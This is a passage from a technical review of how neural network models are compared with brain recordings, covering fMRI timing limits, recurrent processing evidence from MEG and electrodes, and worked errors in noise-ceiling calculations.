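The curves never differ by more than about 4% of the peak. Fitting the same standard curve to both gives betas that differ by about 0.2%, far less than the noise in a typical voxel.

With enough averaging, a researcher might detect the 100-millisecond shift within one voxel. Comparing two voxels is harder because their blood vessels also respond at different speeds. *Resting-state fMRI signals contain spectral signatures of local hemodynamic response timing* reports that the lag varies by several seconds across the brain and can differ even between neighbouring voxels. The region whose BOLD signal rises first may therefore not be the one whose neurons responded first.

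### Feedforward and recurrent activity in one beta

Signals from the eye pass through V1 to higher visual areas in what neuroscientists call the feedforward sweep. Recurrent connections carry signals between neurons within each area and from higher areas back to lower ones.

*What multiplexing means for the interpretation of functional MRI data*, citing work by Gieselmann and Thiele, reports that retinal input alone predicts V1 firing for only the first 50 to 80 milliseconds, after which recurrent signals also affect it. Even if V1 neurons fired five times as fast in the first 80 milliseconds of their response as in the rest of it, those 80 milliseconds would contain only about 12% of the spikes fired while a photograph from the Natural Scenes Dataset was shown for three seconds. The beta for that photograph therefore mostly reflects activity that feedback has had time to change.

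Some V1 responses have no feedforward cause. The same review describes experiments in which part of the visual field was blank, but the matching part of V1 still carried information about what the surrounding scene implied should be there. When people recalled pictures in front of a blank screen, V1 also showed patterns specific to those pictures. Scanning the layers of the cortex separately only partly separates feedforward from feedback signals, because the two mix at every depth.

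This makes a model's score in V1 hard to interpret. An early layer might reproduce the feedforward sweep accurately but still score poorly because most of the beta comes from later activity, while a deeper layer might score well because its features resemble the feedback.

### The order in which features appear

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltages they produce at the scalp. Both track neural activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it much less precisely than fMRI does.

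Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, used MEG to record from 15 people as they viewed 92 images for half a second each. They estimated the activity of three groups of visual areas and applied RSA at each time point. They tested how much of each dissimilarity matrix came from simple image features, from faces, and from the difference between animate and inanimate things.

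Simple features appeared in the earliest areas (V1 to V3) after about 40 milliseconds and peaked at 100. The face distinction peaked at about 130 milliseconds in all three groups of areas. The animate–inanimate distinction peaked in the highest areas at 160 milliseconds and had disappeared by 200. At 260 milliseconds it peaked in the intermediate areas and returned more weakly in the highest ones. The highest areas therefore made this distinction before the intermediate ones, but an fMRI study could find it in both and wrongly conclude that it reached the highest areas through the intermediate ones.

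Kietzmann and colleagues also trained recurrent and feedforward networks to reproduce the MEG data. The feedforward units built up activity gradually, so these networks could also change over time. The researchers compared how the average dissimilarity between images changed over time in the networks and in MEG data not used for training. In the highest areas, the correlation was 0.97 for the recurrent networks and 0.47 for the feedforward networks. The recurrent networks also predicted fMRI data from the same people better. fMRI can therefore help researchers choose between architectures, but here the networks had learned their time course from MEG data. The recurrent networks were also better at recognising objects (74% correct against about 64%), which might explain part of their advantage in predicting fMRI data.

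Electrodes measure the same process more directly. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, Kar et al. (2019) identified 266 "challenge" images, which monkeys and people recognised easily but AlexNet did not, and 149 control images, which AlexNet recognised about as well as the monkeys did. They then recorded from 424 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys and trained a separate decoder on each 10-millisecond window of activity.

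The decoders matched the monkeys' accuracy at a median of 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. The neurons began responding to both kinds at nearly the same time, so the extra 30 milliseconds did not come from a slower signal from the eye. The delay also appeared when the monkeys viewed the images without a task.

AlexNet's match to the neurons depended heavily on the time window. One of its last layers explained 44% of the explainable variance between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when many of the challenge images became decodable. A beta covers both periods, so an fMRI score could not have shown that the model matched the early response much better than the late one.

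These results are strong evidence that the brain continues to process an image after the first sweep, but weaker evidence that a model needs recurrent connections. Kar et al. found that feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than shallower ones, and a recurrent network can be rewritten as a very deep feedforward one. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks with 218 people on objects that were partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled. Larger networks did better and had more human-like difficulties, whether or not they were recurrent. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show which kind of network better matches neural timing.

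fMRI can show the effects of recurrence when an experiment interferes with it. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, showed people 24 objects, each followed by a distracting sequence of textures after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. The early textures are thought to disrupt recurrent processing while sparing the feedforward sweep. In EEG recordings from 31 people, a decoder trained on one condition worked less well on the other from 120 milliseconds onwards, and the gap was largest at 200.

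Scans of 27 people showed the effect in both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, a higher area that responds to objects. With recurrence intact, the higher area's responses shifted from resembling AlexNet's middle layers towards resembling its later ones. The scans could show this shift because the researchers had varied the amount of recurrent processing. If the textures also disturb feedforward signals, the comparison isolates recurrence less well.

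### Video models and the three-second clip

In video, the stimulus itself also changes, in a particular order. Suppose a model feature for "open door" has the values 0, 0.5 and 1 in successive seconds of a three-second clip of a door opening. Played backwards, the clip gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a study that averages activations over the clip cannot use this feature to tell opening from closing.

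fMRI can capture more than that average. If a voxel's neurons followed the feature, the two BOLD curves would be about 1.3 seconds apart, far enough to detect with good data. The usual analysis discards this difference because it assumes steady activity throughout the clip. One response is as far ahead of the assumed timing as the other is behind it, so both directions get the same beta. The version of BOLD Moments with nine one-second estimates per clip preserves some of this timing information, but most model comparisons use the single beta.

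Bang and colleagues also used one beta per clip when they compared video generators. The network that generated the next second scored higher than the one that reconstructed the clip in a group of areas that includes the motion-sensitive area MT (0.436 versus 0.363), but both scored 0.240 in V1.

A second comparison, made within the first network, avoids the differences in input and training between the two networks. The first network processes the observed clip and the future second in parallel, with separate activations for each. The activations for the future second scored 0.334, and those for the observed clip scored 0.211. Adding the activations for the observed clip to those for the future second did not improve the prediction.

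This is better evidence that the activations for the future contain something useful, but not that they contain a prediction. The network generates the future by starting from noise and removing it in 50 steps, and the match was best at the first and noisiest step. At that point, nearly everything the "future" activations contain about the scene must have come from the observed clip, through the network's earlier layers, so they may match the brain because they summarise the clip well.

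Testing for prediction requires checking whether information about an event appears in the brain before the event occurs. One beta per clip cannot show this, and Bang and colleagues list the missing comparison of time courses among their limitations. They also compared the generator with 80 other vision models, but averaged those models' activations over frames or segments of the clip while keeping the generator's in order. The averaging may have removed some information, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the other models.

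Five observers also watched continuations in which the researchers had amplified one layer of the generator at a time. Across eight layers, alignment with the brain correlated with the observers' preferences at 0.75. Layers with richer visual information could score well on both measures, so the correlation does not establish whether the brain and the network predict the future in similar ways.

### Claims about order and claims about content

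fMRI alone cannot test whether a model's layers follow the order of the brain's processing steps. Early layers often predict V1 best and later layers predict higher areas best, which shows that the content of the layers changes in the same direction as the content of the areas. It does not show that the areas compute that content in the same order. Nor can a beta tell a feature that neurons compute in the first sweep from one that they receive through feedback 100 milliseconds later. For the same reason, a recurrent model and a deep feedforward model that produce the same total activity are indistinguishable.

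Claims about what information a region carries depend less on timing. If responses in a region reliably distinguish faces from places, that information was present at some point in the response. Comparisons of which regions carry which kinds of information also remain valid, provided the difference lasts long enough to affect the total response. fMRI may miss a brief distinction, since one lasting 60 milliseconds would occupy only 2% of a three-second response. A model feature that fails to match any voxel might therefore still correspond to something the brain represents briefly.

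### Recovering some of the timing

Many researchers respond to these limits by combining fMRI with MEG or EEG. In one method, they compute a dissimilarity matrix for each brain region from fMRI and for each moment from MEG, then find the moments that best match each region. This can suggest when a region's typical pattern appears. But fMRI supplies only one matrix per region, so the method has trouble with a region whose pattern changes over time, as the animate–inanimate distinction did in the highest areas. Two regions with similar matrices will also seem to be active at the same moments.

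A vision model can instead provide the link between fMRI and MEG. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv3, a network trained on unlabelled images, with fMRI from the eight Natural Scenes participants and MEG from four other people who saw different photographs. For fMRI, they correlated each region's distance from V1 with the depth of the layer that best predicted the region's activity. The correlation was 0.38. For MEG, they correlated each layer's depth with the time at which it best predicted the signal. The paper reports this correlation as 0.96 in the text and 0.84 in a figure caption.

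The MEG result supports the claim that information resembling the model's later layers appears in the brain at later times, which the fMRI result could not. The MEG correlation also developed earlier in the model's training, reaching half its final value after about 0.7% of training, compared with 4% for the fMRI correlation. Distance from V1 is only a rough measure of a region's place in the visual hierarchy. The two datasets also come from different people and images, so they cannot be used to follow the response to one photograph through both space and time.

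*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where timing changes the conclusion. Backpropagation trains a network by sending error signals, called gradients, from the last layer back to the first. The gradients of eight vision models predicted fMRI responses, and improved on the predictions from the models' ordinary activations, especially in higher visual areas. The fMRI result alone might suggest that the brain learns in a similar way. If it did, the gradients of the last layers should match the MEG signal first and those of the early layers afterwards. In DINOv3, however, the gradients of all 12 layers matched the signal best at the same time. The researchers had reduced the MEG data to 30 values a second, so they could have missed a sequence that took less than about 33 milliseconds.

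fMRI can also provide information about the timing of neural responses if the experiment varies the timing of the images. Kim and colleagues scanned ten people while images appeared in different places and rhythms. In three of the nine conditions, images were visible for a total of four seconds out of five, but the number of images was 30, 15 or 5. Neurons that responded steadily to whatever was visible would produce about the same BOLD signal in all three conditions, but neurons that also fired a burst at each change would not. The researchers fitted a model of the neural response in 10-millisecond steps to estimate how long each voxel's neurons combine information, and found longer periods in later visual areas. *Differential sustained and transient temporal processing across visual streams* used a similar approach to predict fMRI responses to images lasting from tens of milliseconds to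 tens of seconds.

These estimates depend on the assumed model of how neurons respond. They describe how long neurons combine information, not the order in which neurons represent an image's features. They also require images shown with varied timing, which neither the Natural Scenes Dataset nor BOLD Moments provides.

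## The noise ceiling: how it is computed and how it goes wrong

A voxel's beta varies each time a person looks at the same photograph, and a model whose only input is the photograph cannot predict this variation. To separate the model's failures from the noise, researchers divide its score by the noise ceiling, the best score the data allow. An error in the ceiling therefore affects every model tested on the same data, and the most common errors make models look better than they are.

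### Signal, noise and the number of showings

Write a voxel's beta for photograph i on showing j as

yᵢⱼ = sᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is the repeatable response to the photograph, and eᵢⱼ is noise that differs at every showing. The signal variance σₛ² is the variance of s across photographs, and the noise variance σₑ² is the variance of e between showings. Averaging n showings leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by n, so the averaged responses have variance σₛ² + σₑ²/n.

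The best possible model predicts sᵢ for every photograph. Its only errors are the averaged noise, so the most variance it can explain is

R²(max) = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²/n)

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the matching limit for a correlation. A model's predictions cannot follow the noise, so they correlate best with the data when they rise and fall exactly with s. That correlation is

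r(max) = σₛ² / (σₛ √(σₛ² + σₑ²/n)) = √R²(max)

For a voxel with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the two ceilings are:

| Showings averaged | Ceiling for explained variance | Ceiling for correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A perfect model would correlate with this voxel at 0.65 if each image were shown three times, as in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and at 0.85 if each clip were shown ten times, as in the BOLD Moments test set. Raw scores from the two datasets are therefore a poor guide to which model is better.

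### Estimating the ceiling from two halves of the data

Researchers estimate the signal variance from the repeated showings. One common way is to split the showings of each photograph into two halves, average the responses within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across photographs.

With four showings, each half averages two. The noise variance in each half-average is 4/2 = 2, and the two halves correlate at 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. This is the reliability of two showings, which is lower than the reliability of all four. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published in 1910 for mental tests, makes the correction:

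reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 0.67 / 1.33 = 0.5

The reliability of 0.5 equals the ceiling for explained variance in the table. The ceiling for a correlation is its square root, 0.71.

The square root of the reliability is easy to forget, because the reliability is itself a correlation. But it is a correlation between two noisy recordings, so noise lowers it twice. When a researcher correlates a model with a recording, only the recording is noisy, so noise lowers that correlation once.

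*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* warns that the split-half method is biased in small samples and can be unreliable when the halves barely correlate. The author's laboratory used it for recordings from neurons, with hundreds of images and about 50 repeats of each. fMRI datasets have far fewer repeats, and the three showings in the Natural Scenes Dataset cannot be split into equal halves. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (2026) deals with this by correlating each showing with the average of the other two, applying the Spearman–Brown formula, and keeping the highest of the three results. For the voxel above, the formula would on average give 0.41 instead of the correct 0.43. Keeping the highest result then raises the estimate by an amount that depends on chance.

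### The missing square root

Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the averaged responses at r = 0.5. The model explains 0.25 of their variance, and a perfect model would explain 0.5, so the first model captures half of the explainable variance. Correlations give the same answer, because the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71, and (0.5/0.71)² is about 0.5. But a researcher who leaves out the square root compares r = 0.5 with a ceiling of 0.5 and wrongly concludes that the model is perfect.

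*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) describes this mistake of treating split-half reliability as the highest correlation a model can reach. Its systematic analysis of the literature suggests that this is the most common reading. Many published statements that a model comes close to the ceiling may therefore be overstated, though each needs checking separately.

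Leaving out the square root multiplies the normalised correlation by 1/√reliability, so it inflates models' scores most in the noisiest regions. With a reliability of 0.9, the inflation is only 5%. For a typical visual voxel in the Natural Scenes Dataset, where the images account for 36% of the variance in the averaged responses, it is 67%. With a reliability of 0.1, the score more than triples.

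A reader often has to look closely to see which ceiling a paper uses. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) split 20 runs of data into random halves and used the Spearman–Brown-corrected correlation between them as the ceiling for their encoding models. The description includes no square root, and without one the number is the right ceiling for explained variance but too low for a correlation.

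Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of taking the square root and then comparing it with an R² score. A perfect model of the example voxel then appears to reach only 71% of the ceiling (0.5/0.71).

### TRIBE's 54%

Even with a correct ceiling, a paper can misreport a correlation as a share of variance. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that predicts fMRI responses to films and television from the video, soundtrack and transcript. The network won a 2025 competition in predicting brain responses. The paper reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and describes this as capturing 54% of explainable variance.

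The 54% is a normalised correlation. d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the model's correlation by a ceiling that does include the square root, but did not square the result. Squaring 0.54 gives 0.29. Squaring each brain area's score before averaging would give a slightly higher figure, because the average of squares exceeds the square of the average when scores vary. By the paper's own ceiling, TRIBE captures about 30% of the explainable variance.

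Another feature of the calculation may instead make the ceiling too high. Each participant saw two of the films twice, and d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated the ceiling from the correlation c between the two viewings. They used √(2c/(1 + c)), which is the ceiling for the average of two viewings, but they do not mention averaging the test responses over viewings. If they did not average them, the ceiling should be √c, which is lower.

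If the scores come from single viewings, the ceiling is too high and the normalised correlation of 0.54 is too low. The model's average correlation was about 0.31, which implies a typical ceiling of 0.31/0.54, or 0.57, and a correlation of about 0.20 between viewings. The single-viewing ceiling would then be 0.44, which would raise the normalised correlation to 0.70 and the explainable variance captured to about 49%. This is a rough estimate, because it treats the average brain area as a real one and assumes that all the videos gave equally reliable responses. But it shows that getting the percentage right depends on how the researchers averaged the test data as well as on the square root.

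### Responses that change between showings or between people

All these formulas assume that the repeatable response is the same every time. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens to five common estimators when it varies, in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*.

The ceiling for averaged responses can be estimated with either the split-half method or the across-trial variance method. The second method measures the noise directly from how much a voxel's response to the same image varies between showings, then subtracts that noise, divided by n, from the variance of the averaged responses to get the signal variance. In the example, the variance of the averaged responses is 2 and that of the averaged noise is 1. The signal variance is therefore 1, half the total, and the ceiling is again √0.5 = 0.71.

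The other three estimate the ceiling for a single trial. Researchers use them mostly when each "trial" is a different person watching the same film. Leave-one-out correlation compares one person's responses with the average of everyone else's. Trial-to-mean correlation makes the same comparison but includes that person in the average. Leave-one-out prediction uses regression to predict a voxel's responses in one person from the other people's voxels, then extrapolates the result to an unlimited number of people.

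| Estimator | If the repeatable response is always the same | If it differs between trials or people |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half with Spearman–Brown | correct, with equal halves and equal noise | too low |
| Across-trial variance | correct | too low |
| Leave-one-out correlation | too low, but improves with more trials | too low, however many trials |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | usually too high, but improves with more trials | too low once there are enough trials |
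| Leave-one-out prediction | too low | too low with realistic amounts of data |

These results apply to long recordings or many images. Small samples add further errors.

To see why the estimates fall, suppose a voxel responds to the content of a photograph at every showing, and on the first showing also responds to how surprising the photograph is. In the average over four showings, content contributes a variance of 0.8, surprise contributes 0.2 and noise contributes 1. Surprise depends on the photograph, so a perfect model could predict that part too, and the true ceiling is √(1/2), or 0.71. But when a researcher splits the showings into halves, only one half includes the first showing. The halves therefore share the response to content but not the response to surprise, and the estimated ceiling is √(0.8/2), or 0.63. The across-trial variance method gives the same answer, because it counts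 the change after the first showing as noise.

Maier and colleagues give the general formula. For across-trial variance, the squared estimate is

(S − V/(n − 1)) / (S + σₑ²/n)

where S is the signal variance of the averaged response and V measures how much the repeatable response varies between trials. In the example, S is 1 and V is 0.6. More showings shrink the error. With ten showings instead of four, the gap between the true and the estimated ceiling falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

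Leave-one-out correlation underestimates the noise ceiling when people's repeatable responses differ, and adding more people does not remove this error. Suppose one person's voxel follows only the faces in a film, while the average voxel at the same location follows a mixture of faces and bodies with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. If faces and bodies vary independently and equally, the two repeatable responses correlate at 0.8, so leave-one-out correlation gives at most 80% of the true ceiling. If the true ceiling is 0.60, the estimate is no more than 0.48, even though an encoding model fitted to that person's own data could reach 0.60.

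Leave-one-out prediction can in principle solve this problem, because the regression can find the right mixture of other people's voxels. But it needs a lot of data. In one dataset that Maier and colleagues used, 16 people watched a 48-minute episode of *Sherlock* in the scanner. Predicting one viewer's V1 voxel from the 296 V1 voxels of each of the other 15 would take 4,440 weights, but the recording has fewer than 2,000 time points. With so many weights, the regression overfits and the estimated ceiling falls. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why studies of language models often report scores above the ceiling.

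In simulated recordings with a known true ceiling, the estimators behaved as the formulas predicted. They followed similar curves on real data: the *Sherlock* scans and two sets of responses to photographs, one from fMRI and one from EEG. This supports the formulas but does not reveal the true ceilings, because simulations with different true ceilings can produce the same curves. If responses differ between trials by an unknown amount, the ceiling for averaged responses could lie anywhere from the estimate up to 1.

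It is still unclear how much a person's responses to the same image really vary between showings. Participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset had to report whether they had seen each photograph before, so their responses could plausibly differ somewhat between the first showing and later ones. Holding sessions on different days could add more variation.

Some errors push the estimate up instead. If noise persists across the showings that a researcher compares, as slow scanner drift can within a run, the estimated signal includes that noise. Very noisy voxels cause another upward error when there are few images, because chance sometimes makes their estimated signal variance negative. Researchers replace the negative values with zero but keep values that chance has made too high, so the average over many such voxels is too high.

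For averaged responses, Maier and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling from across-trial variance, especially with an odd number of showings. When the responses may differ between trials, they treat this estimate as a lower bound on the true ceiling and advise reporting an interval for the model's score. The interval runs from the raw score, which is correct if the true ceiling is 1, to the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. A model that correlates at 0.5 with the voxel that responds to surprise would get an interval from 0.50 to 0.79, which includes the correct value of 0.71.

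In a noisy region, the interval can be too wide to rank models. With an estimated ceiling of 0.20, a model with a raw correlation of 0.15 would get an interval from 0.15 to 0.75.

### The errors side by side

The table applies each error to a model that correlates at 0.5 with the averaged responses of that same voxel.

| Calculation | Ceiling used | Score divided by ceiling | Explainable variance reported |
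|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Result not squared | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| Changing responses counted as noise | 0.63 | 0.79 | 63% |
| Square root left out, true reliability known | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Both of the last two errors | 0.40 | 1.25 | 156% |

A reader can correct a missing square root from the published numbers. Changing responses can also make the ceiling too low, even when the arithmetic is right. That error is harder to correct because its size depends on differences that the usual calculation does not measure.

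A score above the ceiling can be a sign that the ceiling is too low. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* predicted people's fMRI maps for a range of mental tasks, and took the square root when computing the ceiling. Its scores still exceeded the ceiling in 176 of 1,012 cases (17.4%). The five people with the least repeatable data accounted for 42% of these cases, which suggests that their ceilings were too low. A low ceiling can also make a mediocre score look good without the score exceeding the ceiling, and checking for scores above the ceiling would miss this error.

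### Ceilings for RSA and a correction to a well-known result

In RSA, researchers usually estimate the ceiling from differences between people. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes the standard method. For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average of the other people's matrices. For the upper bound, the average includes the person's own matrix, so some of that person's noise appears in both matrices being compared.

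With few people, the lower and upper bounds of the noise ceiling can be far apart. Suppose the shared part of the matrices has a variance of 1 and each person's matrix adds a variance of 4. The true common matrix then correlates with one person's matrix at 0.45. With eight people, as in the Natural Scenes Dataset, the expected lower bound would be 0.36 and the expected upper bound 0.55.

Maier and colleagues note that differences between people do not bias this ceiling the way they bias the ceilings for encoding models. In RSA, the model makes one prediction for everybody, so it could not have captured individual differences. The ceiling must still match the data the model has to explain.

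In 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared computer vision models with the inferior temporal cortex of people and monkeys. Their best model was a weighted combination of AlexNet's layers and signals for object categories. They reported that it "fully explains" the human data, and the noise ceiling appeared to support this claim.

Six years later, Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity*, withdrew that ceiling. The original analysis had averaged the human data across participants to make them comparable with the monkey data, but the ceiling was based on the variation between individual participants. Averaging reduces noise, so a model of the average has a higher ceiling than a model of one person. With the variances above, the ceiling is 0.45 for one person and 0.71 for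 the average of four, so a score of 0.5 would be above the single-person ceiling but well below the ceiling for the average.

Storrs and colleagues then developed a ceiling suited to models with fitted weights. The best model no longer reached even the ceiling's lower bound, although the shortfall was not statistically significant. They said that "fully explains" was an overstatement but that the paper's other claims were unaffected. The correction shows that the data were too noisy to determine whether the model left part of the signal unexplained.

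### Limits on the model's side

The noise ceiling accounts for noise in the test responses but assumes that the model's weights are perfect, as they would be with unlimited training data. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls it a "test-data-noise ceiling". In practice, researchers estimate an encoding model's weights from limited, noisy training data, so a model with exactly the right features can still fall short of the ceiling.

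The ridge penalty can also lower R² without affecting the correlation. If both predictions and responses have an average of zero,

R² = 2rγ − γ²

where γ is the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the measured responses. For the example voxel, a perfect model has r = 0.71 and γ = 0.71, which gives an R² of 0.5. If the penalty shrinks every prediction by half, r stays at 0.71 but R² drops to 0.375. The model would then seem to miss a quarter of the explainable variance, although its predictions are right apart from their scale.

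Models have a reliability of their own. Training starts from random weights, and two networks with the same architecture and training data can end up with different activations. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, propose a ceiling that includes this variation:

r(max) = √(brain reliability × model reliability)

With a brain reliability of 0.5, the ordinary ceiling is √0.5, or 0.71. If networks trained from different starting points agree at only 0.72, the joint ceiling is √(0.5 × 0.72), or 0.60. The same formula applies when one brain recording predicts another, because both are noisy. A noise-free model therefore has an advantage over another person's scan when researchers use brain-to-brain prediction as a yardstick.

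Chen and Bonner tested the formula on simulated brains and models whose true similarity they had set. If the observed similarity falls well below the joint ceiling, noise and random variation cannot explain the gap, so the model and brain must differ. If the similarity reaches the ceiling, the model may be right, or the model and brain data may both be too unreliable to reveal a difference.

They also compared the Natural Scenes Dataset with networks trained from different starting points, separating the activity into patterns ordered by how much variance each explained. The leading patterns were reliable and similar between networks and brains. Among the weaker patterns, the similarity fell quickly, even though many were still reliable in both. The results resembled a simulation in which brains and networks really differed in the weaker patterns. This is evidence of a difference that a single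 overall score could hide, because the leading patterns dominate the score.

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* instead sets model reliability to 1, because a trained network gives the same output every time. Either choice can be correct, depending on the claim. Setting reliability to 1 is right for a claim about one particular network, but differences between training runs matter if the claim is that an architecture or a training task produces brain-like vision. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which models how authentic people judge images to be, measures reliability rather than assuming it is 1. It averages the correlation between predictions over all 45 pairs of ten model variants.

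### Reaching a low ceiling

A low ceiling is easy to reach because noise shrinks the differences between models' scores. In a region with a correlation ceiling of 0.30, a model that matches the noise-free responses perfectly would score 0.30, and one that correlates with them at 0.9 would score 0.27. Noise in the estimated scores could easily hide that gap, even though the second model fails to explain 19% of the signal variance.

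In *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, Bonner and Epstein (2018) used RSA to compare a network trained to classify scenes with the occipital place area, a brain region that responds strongly to scenes. Participants had viewed 50 photographs of indoor spaces. Several of the network's layers reached the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could be expected to reach, but that ceiling was only r = 0.30.

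The result shows that the network captures structure present in the region, but not that it captures all of that structure. Several layers with different activations reached the ceiling, so the data could not show which of them best described the region. Bonner and Epstein also tied the match to a specific kind of information, which a score at the ceiling cannot do. They found that one layer accounted for more than half of the similarity between the region's responses and the paths that people said they would take through the rooms.

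When noise is even stronger, researchers may be unable to tell whether a region contains the structure they are looking for. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) analysed scans of 35 people who had compared nine colours. In hV4, a visual area on the underside of the brain, the lower bound of the RSA ceiling was 0.10 to 0.13, depending on the analysis, and the upper bound was 0.21 to 0.22. For people's reported judgements of colour similarity, the upper bound was 0.89.

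The lower bound in hV4 was higher than chance would explain, so the participants shared some colour structure there. In V1, the lower bound was 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Xu and Kanan write that a ceiling this low cannot show whether V1 lacks a common colour structure or the scans were too noisy to reveal one. The scans also could not distinguish three candidate descriptions of how colours relate to one another. Even at the upper bound in hV4, a perfect model would explain only about 5% of the variance in one person's dissimilarity matrix.

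Better scans would reduce the noise but would not fix another problem with the experiment. The nine colours were evenly spaced around a circle of hues. In the simplest description of colour, rotating this circle by one step leaves all the distances between colours unchanged. A method that matches colours between two systems by distances alone could therefore pair red with orange, orange with yellow and so on, and fit as well as the correct pairing. In a test on activations from 12 vision models, with almost no noise, this kind of matching went badly wrong in 75% of cases, compared with 2% for a different set of nine colours. The noise ceiling cannot detect this problem because it measures how repeatable the data are, not whether the images can distinguish the hypotheses.

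### Repeatable signals and neural activity

Showing each image more times raises the ceiling but doesn't add detail to what the scanner records. With 100 showings per image, the example voxel has a ceiling of 0.98. But if its neurons' preferences for two faces cancel out, a model can reach that ceiling whether it treats the faces as identical or distinguishes them perfectly.

Averaging neighbouring voxels can raise the ceiling while discarding detail. Suppose that 27 voxels have the same signal, each with a signal variance of 1 and independent noise with a variance of 4. With a single showing of each stimulus, one voxel has a correlation ceiling of 0.45, and the average of all 27 has a ceiling of 0.93. If the voxels' signals differed, averaging would remove those differences. In the TRIBE study, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged each participant's voxels into 1,000 areas. They acknowledge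 that this probably improved the signal-to-noise ratio and prevented the model from capturing highly local activity.

The ceiling also depends on how researchers process the scans. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues point out that different ways of estimating the betas give different true ceilings. Denoising software such as GLMsingle can therefore raise the ceiling without any new scans.

Some of the repeatable signal may not come from visual processing. If an exciting moment in a film speeds up everyone's heart, or a moving object draws everyone's gaze, the resulting changes in BOLD recur whenever people watch the film. Maier and colleagues count such changes as signal because a model could in principle predict them from the film. That suits a study whose aim is to predict recordings, but in a study of how the visual cortex represents images, a model could gain part of its score by predicting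 heart rate or eye movements.

The right ceiling therefore depends on the claim being tested. Maier and colleagues' ceiling includes everything repeatable in one person's responses, even quirks that no other brain has. They say that if the aim is to find out whether a model captures what human brains have in common, only the signals most people share should count, and the true ceiling would be lower. A model could then be close to this lower ceiling even if it is far from the ceiling for predicting one person's scans.

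## Proofs and simulations in which the right answer is known

With a correct noise ceiling, researchers can tell how much of the repeatable signal a model predicts, but not whether the model has the right features, because nobody knows exactly what the neurons in a real voxel encode. To find out how far to trust a comparison method, they analyze it algebraically, or build an artificial "brain" whose workings they know and check whether the method identifies it.

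### Different features, identical predictions

An encoding model predicts a voxel's responses as Xw, the model's activations multiplied by the fitted weights. Suppose another model's features are mixtures of the first model's, so that its activations are XA. If the matrix A is invertible, meaning that the mixing can be undone, the second model can use the weights A⁻¹w:

(XA)(A⁻¹w) = Xw

The two models then make the same prediction for every image. In the earlier "faces and bodies together" example, A was a rotation, but the same is true for any invertible A.

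For example, let F and B be the strengths of a face feature and a body feature, and let a voxel respond as 0.6F + 0.2B. A second model has F and the sum F + B. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, it predicts

0.4F + 0.2(F + B) = 0.6F + 0.2B

From the same data, a researcher using the first model might conclude that the voxel codes for faces and, more weakly, for bodies, while one using the second might conclude that it codes for people in general, with an extra response to faces. The same algebra applies when researchers use a linear model to fit sparse autoencoder features to voxels.

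Ridge regression can break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the true features. Fitting XA with a ridge penalty is the same as fitting X with the penalty λ‖A⁻¹w‖² instead of λ‖w‖². If A is a rotation, the two penalties are equal. In the example with F + B, the sum of the squared weights falls from 0.40 to 0.20, so the penalty shrinks the second model's predictions less.

The table shows the resulting R² when F and B vary independently with a variance of 1, the responses contain no noise, and λ is half the number of training images.

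| Voxel's response | R² with F and B | R² with F and F + B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6F + 0.2B | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 0.6F − 0.2B | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Which model wins depends on the sign of one weight. Rescaling F + B to have the same variance as F barely changes the result (0.95 and 0.80).

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016) argue in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* that the assumption behind the ridge penalty suits fMRI badly. A voxel roughly averages nearby neurons, so its weights should be positive and concentrated on one patch of the model's map. Ridge regression only keeps weights small, and allows negative weights anywhere.

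### The case for privileged axes

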